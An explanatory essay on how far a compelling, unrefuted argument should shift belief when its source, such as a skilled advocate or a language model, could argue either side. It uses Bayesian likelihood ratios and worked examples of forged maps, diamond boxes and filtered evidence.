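# How much an argument you cannot refute is worth when its source could argue any side

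## The problem and the ideas needed to analyse it

People usually treat a good argument as a reason to believe its conclusion, and as a stronger reason if they have looked for mistakes in it and found none. This works well as long as good arguments are easier to find for true conclusions than for false ones. It is less reliable when the source can argue persuasively for almost anything, as can a skilled advocate or a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude. How far an argument from such a source should change a person's mind when they can find no fault in it is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Probability theory supplies much of the answer.

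In *I love to be right*, the newsletter writer Ruben recounts second-hand how Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, spent four hours refining the argument of a blog post with a language model. Karpathy found the result convincing. He then asked the model to argue the opposite, and the new argument demolished the first and persuaded him of the opposite view. The two conclusions contradicted each other, so at least one of the arguments that had persuaded him led to a false conclusion, and the feeling of being persuaded didn't help him tell which. If he had made the two requests in the reverse order, he might well have ended up believing his original view.

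Ruben had a milder version of the same experience with his own article about Karpathy. Every week he asks Claude to argue against everything in his draft. This time the objections, including that his core thesis was shaky, sounded so convincing that he nearly rewrote the whole piece before he noticed he was repeating what Karpathy had done. Asking for objections produces them whether the draft is good or bad, so a writer learns very little about the draft merely from receiving them.

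### The thesis

The *source* is whoever or whatever produces the argument, and the *listener* is the person who must decide how far to believe its conclusion. A *case* is the whole set of reasons a source gives for one conclusion. A case is *unrefuted* when the listener has spent some stated amount of effort looking for a flaw and found none. An unrefuted case may still be unsound, because the listener may lack the knowledge or patience to find the flaw.

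The thesis is that if the source would produce an equally compelling case whichever conclusion were true, hearing one case should hardly change what the listener believes.

The condition requires that the listener would hear an equally compelling case for the claim whether it is true or false. A source that can argue either side on request does not automatically meet it, because the source might still argue the true side better, in which case the quality of the argument carries some information. A commenter on *You can get LLMs to say almost anything you want*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses this difference in quality to judge writing. A model told that the user dislikes the author of a text will look for faults in it on the flimsiest grounds, so if the faults it finds are still feeble, the commenter takes that as a good sign about the writing. The ability to argue any side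 is therefore a warning that the condition may hold, but whether it does has to be checked for each source and subject.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability for revising a belief in light of evidence. The belief before the evidence is the *prior*, and the belief after it is the *posterior*. The arithmetic is simplest with *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

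The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same observation if the claim is false. With H for the claim and E for the observation, the rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The formula follows from the ordinary version of the theorem, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). If we write the same equation for "not H" and divide the first equation by the second, P(E) cancels, leaving the formula above.

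Suppose it rains in a town on one night in five. Before looking out of the window, a resident gives overnight rain a probability of 20%, or odds of 1:4. The pavement is wet after 90% of rainy nights and, because street cleaners sometimes hose it down, after 30% of dry nights. The resident looks out and sees a wet pavement. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Rain is now much more likely than before, but still less likely than not.

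Now suppose that the cleaners hose down the street before dawn every day. The pavement is then wet every morning whether or not it rained, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of rain stays at 20%. The pavement looks just as wet as before, and the only difference is how it would have looked after a dry night, so a resident who has never heard of the cleaners will keep inferring rain from it every morning.

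Likelihood ratios from several observations can be multiplied together, as long as each ratio takes the earlier observations as given. Suppose the odds that it rained overnight are 3:4 after you see wet pavement. If, on mornings when the pavement is wet, a wet car roof is twice as likely after rain as after a dry night, then seeing a wet roof raises the odds to 6:4, or a 60% probability of rain.

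When the rule is applied to arguments, the claim is the source's conclusion, and the observation is that the source made a compelling case for it that the listener could not refute. If the listener would have met such a case whether or not the conclusion was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. A listener who gave the conclusion 10% beforehand should stay at 10%, and the same holds for one who gave it 90%. The thesis includes the word "hardly" because the ratio is rarely exactly 1. A ratio of 1.1, for example, moves a listener from 50% to about 52%.

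Some people become more hostile to a claim when they hear a slick argument for it. Under the rule, that reaction is correct only if the ratio is below 1, meaning that compelling arguments for the claim turn up more often when it is false than when it is true.

### Epistemic learned helplessness

*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), a lightly edited repost of an old LiveJournal essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, describes the problem from the listener's side. Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to describe an animal or person that has stopped trying to escape a bad situation after repeated failure. Alexander applied the phrase to people who refuse to be persuaded by arguments because they know they cannot evaluate them.

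Alexander was responding to a friend's complaint that few people have the basic skill of believing arguments, which means accepting a conclusion once someone has proved it to them. He agreed at first, but some hours later decided that the skill would be a disaster for most people who acquired it. He thinks he could out-argue the average uneducated person on most topics, whether or not he was right, and he knows that experts could do the same to him in their fields.

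Alexander's main example is the pseudohistory he read when he was young, including *Ages in Chaos* by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient Near East. The book seemed so obviously correct that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed devastating, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which made him feel silly for having doubted, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Several were almost as gifted as Velikovsky and seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories were mutually exclusive. They variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a shift in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and that he would accept what professors of archaeology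 believe.

A reader who is convinced by incompatible theories can soundly infer that he is gullible, and he can put numbers on the inference. Of four theories that exclude one another, at most one is true, so if he finds all four books convincing, at least three have convinced him of something false. This tells him roughly how often a false theory in this field persuades him, which limits the likelihood ratio, because the probability that a true theory persuades him cannot exceed 1. If false theories persuade him nine times in ten, the ratio is at most 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1.

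Alexander probably sampled the ablest cranks, and the average false theory is probably much less convincing than theirs. But able cranks are also the ones who find readers, so his sample may fairly represent the theories readers encounter. Velikovsky defended only one theory, so the source that can argue any side here is the whole genre, which has a persuasive author for nearly every theory. The arithmetic is the same as for a single author who could argue for any of them.

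Alexander's justification is Bayesian. If he knows that a false argument sounds just as convincing as a true one, then "argument convincingness provides no evidence either way", and he should ignore it and stick with his prior. But when he describes his policy, he says that he will nod, agree that the argument makes complete sense, and then refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the speaker is right. The Bayesian justification does not support that refusal, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves a 5% belief at 5% rather than lowering it to zero.

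He also limits the policy, and readers who cite the essay as a general excuse for ignoring arguments leave the limits out. His own helplessness covers "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about", and he trusts his reasoning almost everywhere else. He thinks that for most people, most of the time, acting on any argument they cannot answer is the wrong strategy, or at least the last skill to learn, after all those that help tell correct ideas from incorrect ones. His model of good practice is doctors, who are slow to trust a plausible claim until it has gone through repeated studies and meta-analyses, and who rely on institutions to filter the results. They do change their minds, but because of this tested evidence rather than how convincing a claim sounds.

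Alexander admits that the policy has costs. Someone who follows it keeps whatever prior his surroundings gave him, and in some circles the idea that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. Alexander also suspects that people who never develop this kind of helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that they are also the only people who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He offers no data on how those two effects compare.

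### The hired arguer and the curious inquirer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, started from the source instead in *The Bottom Line* (2007). He imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, A and B, exactly one of which contains a diamond. Several imperfect signs indicate which one. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to carry a blue stamp, and perhaps less likely to be shiny. A clever arguer offers to argue for the box of whichever owner pays him more, and the owner of box B bids higher. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B therefore contains the diamond. He then fills the space above with every sign that favours B (it has a blue stamp, A is shiny, B is lighter) and leaves out every sign that favours A.

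A curious inquirer, unlike the arguer, lists and weighs all the signs on both boxes before she writes at the bottom of her sheet that B contains the diamond with a probability of 85%. The two sheets may look much alike, but only hers would have had a different last line if the signs had been different.

Yudkowsky's point is that the value of the arguer's conclusion as evidence is already fixed at the moment he writes it. Imagine the auction taking place many times over. Among all the occasions on which the arguer writes "B", the diamond is in box B some fixed fraction of the time, and nothing that he later adds higher up the page can alter that fraction. His conclusion is evidence of who paid more. Whether it is also evidence about the diamond depends on the bidding, and Yudkowsky leaves this open. Owners who think a good case can be made for their box may be readier to hire an arguer, or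 owners who fear that their box is empty may bid higher. If the owners cannot read the signs at all, the bids have no connection with the contents and the likelihood ratio of the arguer's conclusion is 1. (The signs that he lists are another matter, since a hired advocate may say only true things.)

Yudkowsky meant the parable mainly as a warning about one's own thinking. A driver whose brakes squeal, and who does not want to pay for repairs, can start looking for reasons why the car is fine. He is then acting as his own clever arguer, and his real rule is never to repair anything expensive. Yudkowsky explicitly denies offering a "Fully General Counterargument", an objection that can be used against any argument one dislikes. If a clever arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime. A reply in the comments on *The Bottom Line*, apparently Yudkowsky's own, adds that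 a person reading someone else's article does need to know whether its arguments are a biased sample.

The two essays describe separate ways a case can lose its value. In Yudkowsky's parable, the arguer's conclusion is uninformative because money decided which side he took. Alexander learned nothing from finding a theory convincing, because false theories convinced him as easily as true ones would have. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a hired arguer who stumbled whenever his client's box was empty would reveal whether it was empty, even if money had decided which client he represented. The thesis applies in full only when neither the side argued nor the quality of the case depends on the truth.

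### Why language models fit the description

A language model resembles an arguer who will work for either owner at almost no charge. One line in the prompt, the text that the user types, can set its side. In TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about something I strongly believed*, a journalist wary of handing decisions to chatbots typed "Convince me humans should outsource more decisions to AI" and was nearly persuaded. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory, so its side had no connection with the truth. Users can also set the side without noticing. *You can get LLMs to say almost anything you want* reproduces a conversation in which ChatGPT drifted towards a conspiracy theory about the attacks of 11 September 2001 and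 back as the user's framing changed, although it refused when asked directly to argue for the theory. A book like Velikovsky's takes years to write, and few people will spend years on a conclusion that they have no reason to believe, so the labour used to filter out some of the worst cases. "Work costs nothing to an LLM", wrote the software engineer Bryan Cantrill, quoted by Willison (2026). Cantrill was complaining about bloated code, but the remark also applies to arguments, because a model can write a case for each side in less time than a person needs to read one.

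## Calculating what an unrefuted argument is worth

A listener who has heard a compelling case has observed two things: which side the source argued, and how well its case stood up. Let H be the claim, S the event that the source argued for H, and C the event that the listener found the case compelling and unrefuted. The probability of S and C together is the probability of S multiplied by the probability of C given S. If we write that out once supposing H true and once supposing it false, the likelihood ratio splits into two parts:

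P(S and C | H) / P(S and C | not H) = [P(S | H) / P(S | not H)] × [P(C | S, H) / P(C | S, not H)]

The left-hand bracket, the *side factor*, is how much more often the source takes this side when the claim is true than when it is false. The right-hand bracket, the *case factor*, is how much more often the source's case survives the listener's scrutiny when the claim is true than when it is false, once the source has taken this side.

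Suppose a museum holds 1,000 old maps, of which 200 are forgeries. The curator cannot tell them apart, so she gives each map a 20% probability of being forged. A dealer who is free to argue either side argues "forged" for 70% of the forged maps and 20% of the genuine ones, which makes the side factor 3.5. If she fails to refute his cases for forgery four times as often when the map is forged, the case factor is 4. Multiplying the two factors gives 14, which raises the odds of forgery from 1:4 to 14:4, a probability of 78%. If the curator had instead told him to argue for forgery on every map, the side factor would be 1, and only the case factor of 4 would change the odds. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also fixed the side factor at 1 by assigning GPT-4o's side at random.

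For the thesis to hold exactly, the product of the side factor and the case factor must be 1. The two could cancel, for instance at 2 and 0.5, if people who argue for falsehoods are rarer but rehearse more. Otherwise, both factors must equal 1.

### A modest arguer and a brilliant one

Suppose the curator assigns the side, so only the case factor matters, and asks for a separate case that each of the 1,000 maps is a forgery. A moderately skilled arguer makes a case she cannot refute for 60% of the forged maps and 15% of the genuine ones. A brilliant arguer does so for 95% of the forged maps and 90% of the genuine ones.

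| Arguer and outcome | Forged maps | Genuine maps | Likelihood ratio | Probability of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest, no flaw found | 120 | 120 | 4 | 50% |
| Modest, flaw found | 80 | 680 | 0.47 | 11% |
| Brilliant, no flaw found | 190 | 720 | 1.06 | 21% |
| Brilliant, flaw found | 10 | 80 | 0.5 | 11% |

The brilliant arguer's cases are more impressive, but they move the curator only from 20% to 21%, while the modest arguer's cases move her to 50%. The brilliant arguer's success is less informative because most of the extra successes are on genuine maps, where the claim of forgery is false. Greater skill would strengthen the evidence if it helped only with forged maps. An arguer who succeeded on 95% of the forged maps and still only 15% of the genuine ones would have a ratio of 6.3 and would take her to 61%.

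The brilliant arguer's failures are much stronger evidence than his successes. A success multiplies the odds that a map is forged by 19/18, and a failure halves them. The effects are unequal because the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the prior. Here 91% of the maps end up at about 21% and 9% at about 11%, which averages to 20%. If success is nearly certain, it can hardly raise the probability, and the rare failure has to lower it by much more. A curator who raised her estimate after every success and ignored the failures would gradually come to think everything in the museum was forged.

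Finding a flaw in an argument can lower the odds of its conclusion, which seems to conflict with elementary logic, where a bad argument for a claim does not make the claim false. The essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* quotes a distinction from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* that helps here. To *counter* an argument is to give another argument for the opposite conclusion. To *invalidate* it is to find a false premise or a step that does not follow, which only removes that argument as a reason to believe the conclusion. The curator who finds a flaw has invalidated the case for forgery but has not proved that the map is genuine. Her odds of forgery still fall, because someone who can nearly always produce a sound-looking case for forgery could not produce one for this map. That inference depends on his having tried, so a flaw in a careless source's first answer is much weaker evidence.

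The percentages depend on both the arguer and the listener. If the curator took a course in papermaking, she might be able to refute the brilliant arguer on most of the genuine maps, so that his cases survived on only 30% of them. A case that survived would then have a ratio of about 3.2 and would raise her probability to 44%.

### Two strong cases, and a case that is always strong

People who worry about clever sources often say that there are equally good arguments on both sides. This describes the actual world, while the case factor compares the actual world with one in which the claim has the opposite truth value. Neither condition implies the other.

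Suppose the modest arguer is equally good in both directions, succeeding 60% of the time when he argues the true side of a map's history and 15% of the time when he argues the false side. For one map, he makes an unrefuted case that it is forged, then an equally strong one that it is genuine. The first case multiplies the curator's odds of forgery by 4 and the second divides them by 4, so she ends at the 20% where she began. The case factor was still 4 for each. If she had heard only the case for forgery, she would have been right to move to 50%, unless she already knew that he could argue equally well that this particular map was genuine. Knowing that would change her odds as much as hearing the second case.

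An arguer can also make a stronger case for one side regardless of the truth. Forgery makes a better story than authenticity because it has a motive and a villain, so he might make a compelling case for forgery on 90% of maps and for authenticity on 20%, whether or not the maps are forged. His two cases for a given map will usually differ greatly in strength, but the difference is not evidence about the map's history. Each case is as likely to be compelling for a forged map as for an authentic one, so the case factor is 1 for both.

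Only the second arrangement makes a single case worthless on its own. Karpathy's experience of being persuaded in both directions showed something closer to the first. If the two arguments seemed equally strong, he had good reason to return to the view he held before hearing either. But he could not learn from one episode how often the model would persuade him of something false, which is what the case factor depends on.

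### Ten arguments from one source

A source that has made one good argument can usually make more, and ten are more impressive than one. If the curator simply multiplied ten ratios of 4, the combined ratio would be about a million, and the curator would be nearly certain that the map is forged.

But each ratio has to be calculated given the earlier observations, and here those observations change the later ratios. Suppose all ten of the modest arguer's arguments survive when the records of a map's ownership are too thin for the curator to refute him, and none survive otherwise. Suppose also that 60% of forged maps and 15% of genuine maps have thin records. The curator learns from his first success that the records are thin, so that success has a ratio of 4. She should then expect the other nine arguments to succeed whether the map is forged or genuine, so each has a ratio of 1. After ten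 arguments she is still at 50%, the same as after one.

Counting a source's arguments as independent evidence can mislead a listener even when each argument is very weak. If the curator gives each of the brilliant arguer's points a ratio of 1.06, ten of them raise her probability from 20% to 30%, and a hundred raise it to 98%. A language model can write a hundred in a few minutes. It is safer to treat everything the source says for one conclusion as a single observation, and to ask how probable a case of that length and quality would be if the conclusion were false. Additional sources help only to the extent that their errors are independent, and two models trained on much the same text may mislead the same listener about the same maps.

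### Weak evidence rather than none

dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, objected to Yudkowsky's parable of the hired arguer that making a convincing argument takes work and does not always succeed. For many false claims, an arguer with ordinary resources cannot do it. A convincing case therefore shows at least that the claim is one for which such an arguer can find a convincing case, and true claims are more often of this kind. If convincing arguments for falsehoods come easily, dkl9 adds, the listener is being convinced by the wrong things.

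In these terms, the objection is that the case factor is usually above 1. This is very likely correct and consistent with the thesis. The remaining dispute is about how large the factor is, and two things make it smaller than the objection suggests.

One condition is that the arguer has ordinary resources. Someone who has read more, writes better and can make a hundred attempts can produce arguments you can't refute for more false claims. As the number of false claims he can't do this for approaches zero, the case factor approaches 1, provided he also succeeds with nearly all the true ones.

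The other is that the listener has often already ruled out the false claims that nobody could defend. Suppose half of the museum's 800 genuine maps have complete ownership records, so that even the brilliant arguer cannot make a case against them. He still succeeds on 90% of the other 400, which gives him 190 forged maps and 360 genuine ones over the whole collection. The case factor is now 2.1, and a successful case raises the curator's probability of forgery from 20% to about 35%, which looks like real evidence. But if she first reads the ownership records herself, she can set aside 400 maps as certainly genuine, and the probability of forgery for each of the rest is 200 in 600, or 33%. The arguer's success then raises it only to about 35%, so nearly all of the apparent force of his case came from the records.

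So the objection is strongest when the arguer would fail for reasons the listener could not have seen beforehand. If the arguer had access to the records and the curator did not, she could learn something about what was in them from his ability to build a case. The objection is weakest for questions on which informed people already disagree, because the indefensible answers have already been rejected. Those are also the questions people are most likely to want argued.

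### A valid argument is valid whoever offers it

A second, more fundamental objection is that the source of an argument doesn't matter if the listener knows that the argument is valid and its premises are true. An argument is *valid* if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, so in this case the conclusion is true regardless of who supplied the argument or what else he could have argued. For example, a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational is no worse when it comes from a swindler.

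All of this is right, but the listener observes only that he has checked the argument and it seems valid to him. If the premises are true and the conclusion is false, the argument must contain a faulty step, so it can seem valid only if he misses the fault. If he misses it with probability *m*, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*m*, for the same reason that Alexander could learn only a limited amount from a convincing pseudohistory.

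In a short piece of arithmetic, the listener might miss a fault only one time in a thousand, so *m* is 0.001. The ratio could then be close to 1,000, enough to move him from 20% to 99.6%, and he can ignore the character of the source. In a long philosophical argument on an unfamiliar subject, he might miss the fault half the time. The ratio is then at most 2, which can move him from 20% to no more than 33%. The source matters here because *m* depends on who made the argument. Honest mistakes are more or less random, and some are easy to spot. A source that is trying to persuade will discard the drafts with visible faults and send the one whose fault this listener is likely to miss.

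A longer argument is more likely to contain a faulty step that the listener missed. If one in a hundred of the steps a listener approves is faulty, and the faults are independent, the probability that every step in a fifty-step argument is sound is about 61%. Doubt about premises accumulates in the same way: five independent premises at 90% each are all true only 59% of the time. *One Man's Modus Ponens* compares logic to pipes, which can carry water but cannot make it. A valid argument guarantees only that its conclusion is at least as probable as its premises are jointly, though the conclusion may be more probable on other grounds.

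### Why an argument can teach anyone anything

In standard probability theory, a rational person learns nothing from the content of a *pure* argument, which is one that contains no new facts and only draws out what follows from things already known. The theory requires his degrees of belief to be *coherent*, which means that no set of bets based on them would lose in every possible state of the world. If the premises entail the conclusion, they do so in every possible state, so anyone who bets against the entailment is certain to lose. A coherent reasoner must therefore be *logically omniscient*, giving every entailment a probability of 1 from the start. Any pure argument then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 for him, whoever gives it. He might still learn something from the fact that the source chose to argue for this side, but that fact is about the source and is not part of the argument.

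People do not see every logical consequence of what they believe. The statistician I. J. Good gave the name *dynamic probability* to a degree of belief that changes through thinking alone, as when a chess player revises his opinion of a position by analysing it further. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed that coherence should apply only to the possibilities that a person has not yet ruled out, instead of to everything that logic permits. The philosopher Garber turned this idea into a formal model in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). He thought the standard theory's treatment of logic was absurd, because failing to know the smallest prime above one million is no more irrational than failing to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

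Garber was trying to solve a puzzle that Clark Glymour had raised about the history of science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by pointing out that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Since the oddity was already certain, its probability was 1, and by Bayes' rule an observation with a probability of 1 cannot raise the probability of anything. Yet it seems plain that Einstein's confidence went up. Garber's answer was that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that his theory entailed the oddity, which was a piece of mathematics rather than a new fact about Mercury.

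To make room for such a discovery, Garber treats the Bayesian method as a pocket calculator for one problem at a time, not as a design for a robot scientist that knows all of logic. The user treats "the theory entails the observation" as a single unanalysed sentence, which may be true or false as far as the user knows. Garber adds the rule that anyone certain both of A and that A entails B must be certain of B. He proves that a person can obey this rule, remain coherent, and still be unsure about almost every entailment.

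He gives a numerical example in which the observation is already certain. The theory has a probability of 0.4, as does the statement that it entails the observation, and the probabilities combine as follows:

| | Theory entails the observation | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Theory true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Theory false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Discovering the entailment rules out the right-hand column. The theory's probability becomes 0.3 / 0.4, so it rises from 40% to 75%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Garber chose these numbers to show that such a rise is possible. He admits that he has only an intuition about the historical question of whether Einstein's beliefs really had this structure.

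Garber's scientist becomes certain of the entailment, but a listener who has merely failed to find a flaw in an argument for it does not. The same table shows how much less the listener's confidence in the theory should rise. Suppose he accepts an argument for the entailment 95% of the time when the entailment holds and 10% of the time when it does not, whether or not the theory is true. Accepting the argument then raises the theory's probability from 40% to 67%, most of the way to Garber's 75%. If he would accept the argument 90% of the time when the entailment does not hold, the probability rises only from 40% to 41%. Limited reasoners can learn from pure arguments because they have not already drawn every conclusion, but the same limits also keep them from spotting some bad arguments.

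*Putting on the Garber Style?*, by Howson, argues that Garber's model and its successors have serious internal difficulties, that no approach of this kind can solve Glymour's puzzle, and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning solves it without them. Even if he is right about Einstein, people still learn from proofs, and a theory of belief has to accommodate that. The curator's calculation does not depend on this dispute. She needs only to know how often cases of a certain kind survive her scrutiny when the maps are forged and how often they do when the maps are genuine, which she could in principle find by counting.

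### Rejecting a premise because the conclusion is incredible

A listener can be right to reject a conclusion even after accepting that the argument is valid and failing to say which premise is wrong. Learning that A entails B rules out one combination, A true and B false. Someone who was sure of A must now accept B (*modus ponens*), while someone who was sure that B is false must now reject A (*modus tollens*). The philosopher G. E. Moore used *modus tollens* against arguments that nobody can know there is an external world, because he was more confident that he had a hand than of any premise in the sceptic's argument.

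Most people are not sure about either the premises or the conclusion, so how much each belief should change depends on how probable they thought each was. Suppose a listener gives the premises, taken together, a 70% chance of being true and the conclusion 5%, and sees no connection between them. Before hearing the argument, he should think there is a 66.5% chance (0.7 × 0.95) that the premises are true and the conclusion false. The argument shows that this combination is impossible. If he learns nothing else from it, he scales up the remaining possibilities, which total 33.5%, until they add up to 100%. The conclusion rises from 5% to 15%, and the premises fall from 70% to 10%. If he had started with 99% for the premises, he would have ended with about 84% for the conclusion. Garber proves a general version of the first result, that if A entails B, the probability of A approaches zero as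 the probability of B does.

*One Man's Modus Ponens* gives the example of an argument about God by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Assuming that current cosmology is correct, Parfit wrote that fewer than one in a billion billion of the possible initial conditions would have produced a universe that allows life. He argued that even atheists cannot think God that improbable, so they should find a creator a better explanation than chance. William Flesch replied that the chance of the cosmology being wrong is far greater than one in a billion billion. Parfit's argument relied on that cosmology, and nobody could be confident enough in it to justify such extreme odds.

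Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against the simulation argument (roughly, that we may well be living in a computer simulation) or the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity may end fairly soon. He has also never met anyone who fully accepts these arguments and lives accordingly, and he finds this commendable. The calculation supports him as long as "not accepting" an argument means still giving its conclusion a low probability after adjusting that probability a little.

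*One Man's Modus Ponens* warns that this way of answering arguments can license fanaticism. It cites Thomas Nagel's account of the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who compares a believer to someone who is accused of a crime on convincing evidence but clearly remembers not committing it. On this view, the believer's faith in the resurrection can withstand the biological evidence about dead bodies, just as the memory can withstand the evidence in court. A person could protect any belief by claiming that much certainty for it. The arithmetic does set some limits, because someone who keeps the same probabilities for the premises and the conclusion has ignored the argument. The listener in the example above had to triple his probability for the conclusion and give up most of his confidence in the premises, which he may be relying on elsewhere.

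The arithmetic does not show whether his 5% was reasonable to begin with. In 2011, an experiment appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists who found this incredible were right to suspect the measurement, which turned out to contain a timing error. In antiquity, astronomers reasoned that if the Earth moved around the Sun, the stars should appear to shift over the year unless they were immensely far away. Nobody could see a shift, and such distances seemed incredible, so opponents of the theory wrongly rejected the Earth's motion.

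## True statements chosen to favour one side

A listener can check every statement in a case, find each one true, and still end up with a false belief, because the source chose which statements to include. *Selective truth*, also called paltering, is the use of true statements to suggest a false conclusion. LessWrong's reference page *Filtered Evidence* uses the broader term *filtered evidence* for evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis, whether or not that hypothesis is true.

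*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) returns to the hired arguer from the diamond auction, who must now by law say only true things but need not say everything he knows. The listener cannot look at the boxes herself. When he tells her that box B has a blue stamp, she seems obliged to raise her probability that it holds the diamond, since the stamp is real and favours a diamond. But if the box has enough signs for him to choose from, he could make her believe whatever he liked, which cannot be right.

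Yudkowsky answers that she must take into account both the blue stamp on the box and the fact that this arguer chose to mention it. He compares her position to the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize is behind one of three doors. A game-show contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, she should switch to door 3, which has the prize two times in three. If he always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are now equally likely to have the prize. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the prize, she should stay with door 1. The contestant sees the same empty room in all three cases, but her best choice depends on the host's rule for opening doors.

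### Ten signs and three ways of choosing among them

Suppose a box has ten signs. Each is favourable with probability 0.6 if the box holds a diamond and 0.4 if it is empty, independently of the others. The listener starts with a 50% estimate that the box holds a diamond. The owner of the box has hired an advocate, so the side factor is 1 and only the case he makes can change her estimate. The advocate shows her three genuine favourable signs.

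| How the advocate chooses | Chance of this display if there is a diamond | Chance if the box is empty | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks three signs at random | 21.6% | 6.4% | 3.4 | 77% |
| Shows exactly three favourable signs whenever he has them | 98.8% | 83.3% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Shows every favourable sign he has | 4.2% | 21.5% | 0.20 | 16% |

If he picked at random, each favourable sign has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and three together have a ratio of 1.5³, or about 3.4. If he always shows exactly three favourable signs, the listener learns only that the box has at least three, which is true of nearly all boxes with diamonds and most empty ones. If he shows every favourable sign, she can work out that the other seven are unfavourable. Each of those has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.6, so all ten signs have a combined ratio of about 0.20.

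The same three true statements can raise her probability a lot, hardly change it or lower it sharply, depending on which rule the advocate follows. Often she will not know which one it is. If she thinks the second and third rules are equally likely, she should average the chances of the display under each, which gives 51.5% with a diamond and 52.4% without. The ratio is 0.98, so her probability barely changes. But she should now give the second rule a probability of 88%, because showing exactly three signs is much more common under that rule.

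How he chose the signs stops mattering if she already knows what he left out. If she has read the other seven signs herself, the three he shows her multiply her odds by the full 3.4, even if he chose them to deceive her. Yudkowsky uses a similar point to warn against dismissing unwelcome arguments as filtered. People annoyed by an argument usually know the subject and their own side's best points already, so they have no reason to imagine that the arguer is hiding further evidence in their favour. The caution about filtered evidence applies to someone hearing about a subject for the first time, and from one side only.

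### A case weaker than expected

Under the third rule, three signs in favour of a diamond made a diamond less likely. In a 2019 post on the economics site Econlib, Bryan Caplan gave general advice based on this kind of inference. He wrote that readers of an article arguing for a claim should ask whether its evidence is stronger or weaker than they would have expected, and become less confident in the claim if it is weaker. They should be especially put off by a mediocre argument from a brilliant friend, because if even he cannot do better, there may be no better argument. The curator learned something from the brilliant arguer's failures at the museum for the same reason.

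The listener has to use the expectation she had before the source began to speak. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay suggested that she should lower her probability as soon as she learns that a clever arguer will speak, then raise it again as he makes his points. Yudkowsky replied that her probability should start at 50%, rise with each point, and fall suddenly when he says "Therefore" and she realises that he has no more points. The ten signs show how large the fall can be when the listener knows that the advocate will go through every favourable sign, one at a time.

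| Favourable signs so far | Probability of a diamond while he may have more | Probability if he stops there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4% |
| 3 | 54% | 16% |
| 5 | 69% | 50% |
| 7 | 87% | 84% |

His first sign barely changes her estimate, because almost every box has at least one. If he stops at five signs because he has no more, her estimate returns to 50%. If something else cuts him off, such as a word limit or a request for exactly three reasons, she learns nothing from his stopping and should keep the figure in the middle column. Another commenter added that people usually lead with their best points, so a run of weak ones counts against the arguer's claim even before he stops.

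Econlib readers raised objections that limit Caplan's advice. One pointed out that the arrival of an article can itself be evidence. If studies supporting a claim are rare, a new one may make the claim more probable, even if it is weak for a study of its kind. The same reader doubted that people on social media present the best case they can, because they mostly post to build alliances and status. Another noted that, under Caplan's rule, the same link could count against a claim if a genius sends it but for the claim if a fool does. That can make sense, because the genius could probably have found something better if it existed. But the inference holds only if the sender looked hard and would have shared what they found, and often neither is true of a friend passing on links.

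*Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of notes on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, applies the idea to the *backfire effect*, a reported tendency for people to believe something more strongly after reading a correction. The notes reproduce a calculation from an online chat. It assumes that the quality of arguments for a claim follows a bell curve with a mean of 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. An advocate shows his four best arguments, with qualities of 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07, all better than the average argument for a true claim. If he had only these four, the likelihood ratio is about 2.3 in favour of the claim. If he chose them from six, it is 1.29, and if he chose them from ten, it is 0.40, which is evidence against the claim. The ratio falls because every argument he held back must be worse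 than 1.07, and six such arguments are much more likely if the claim is false.

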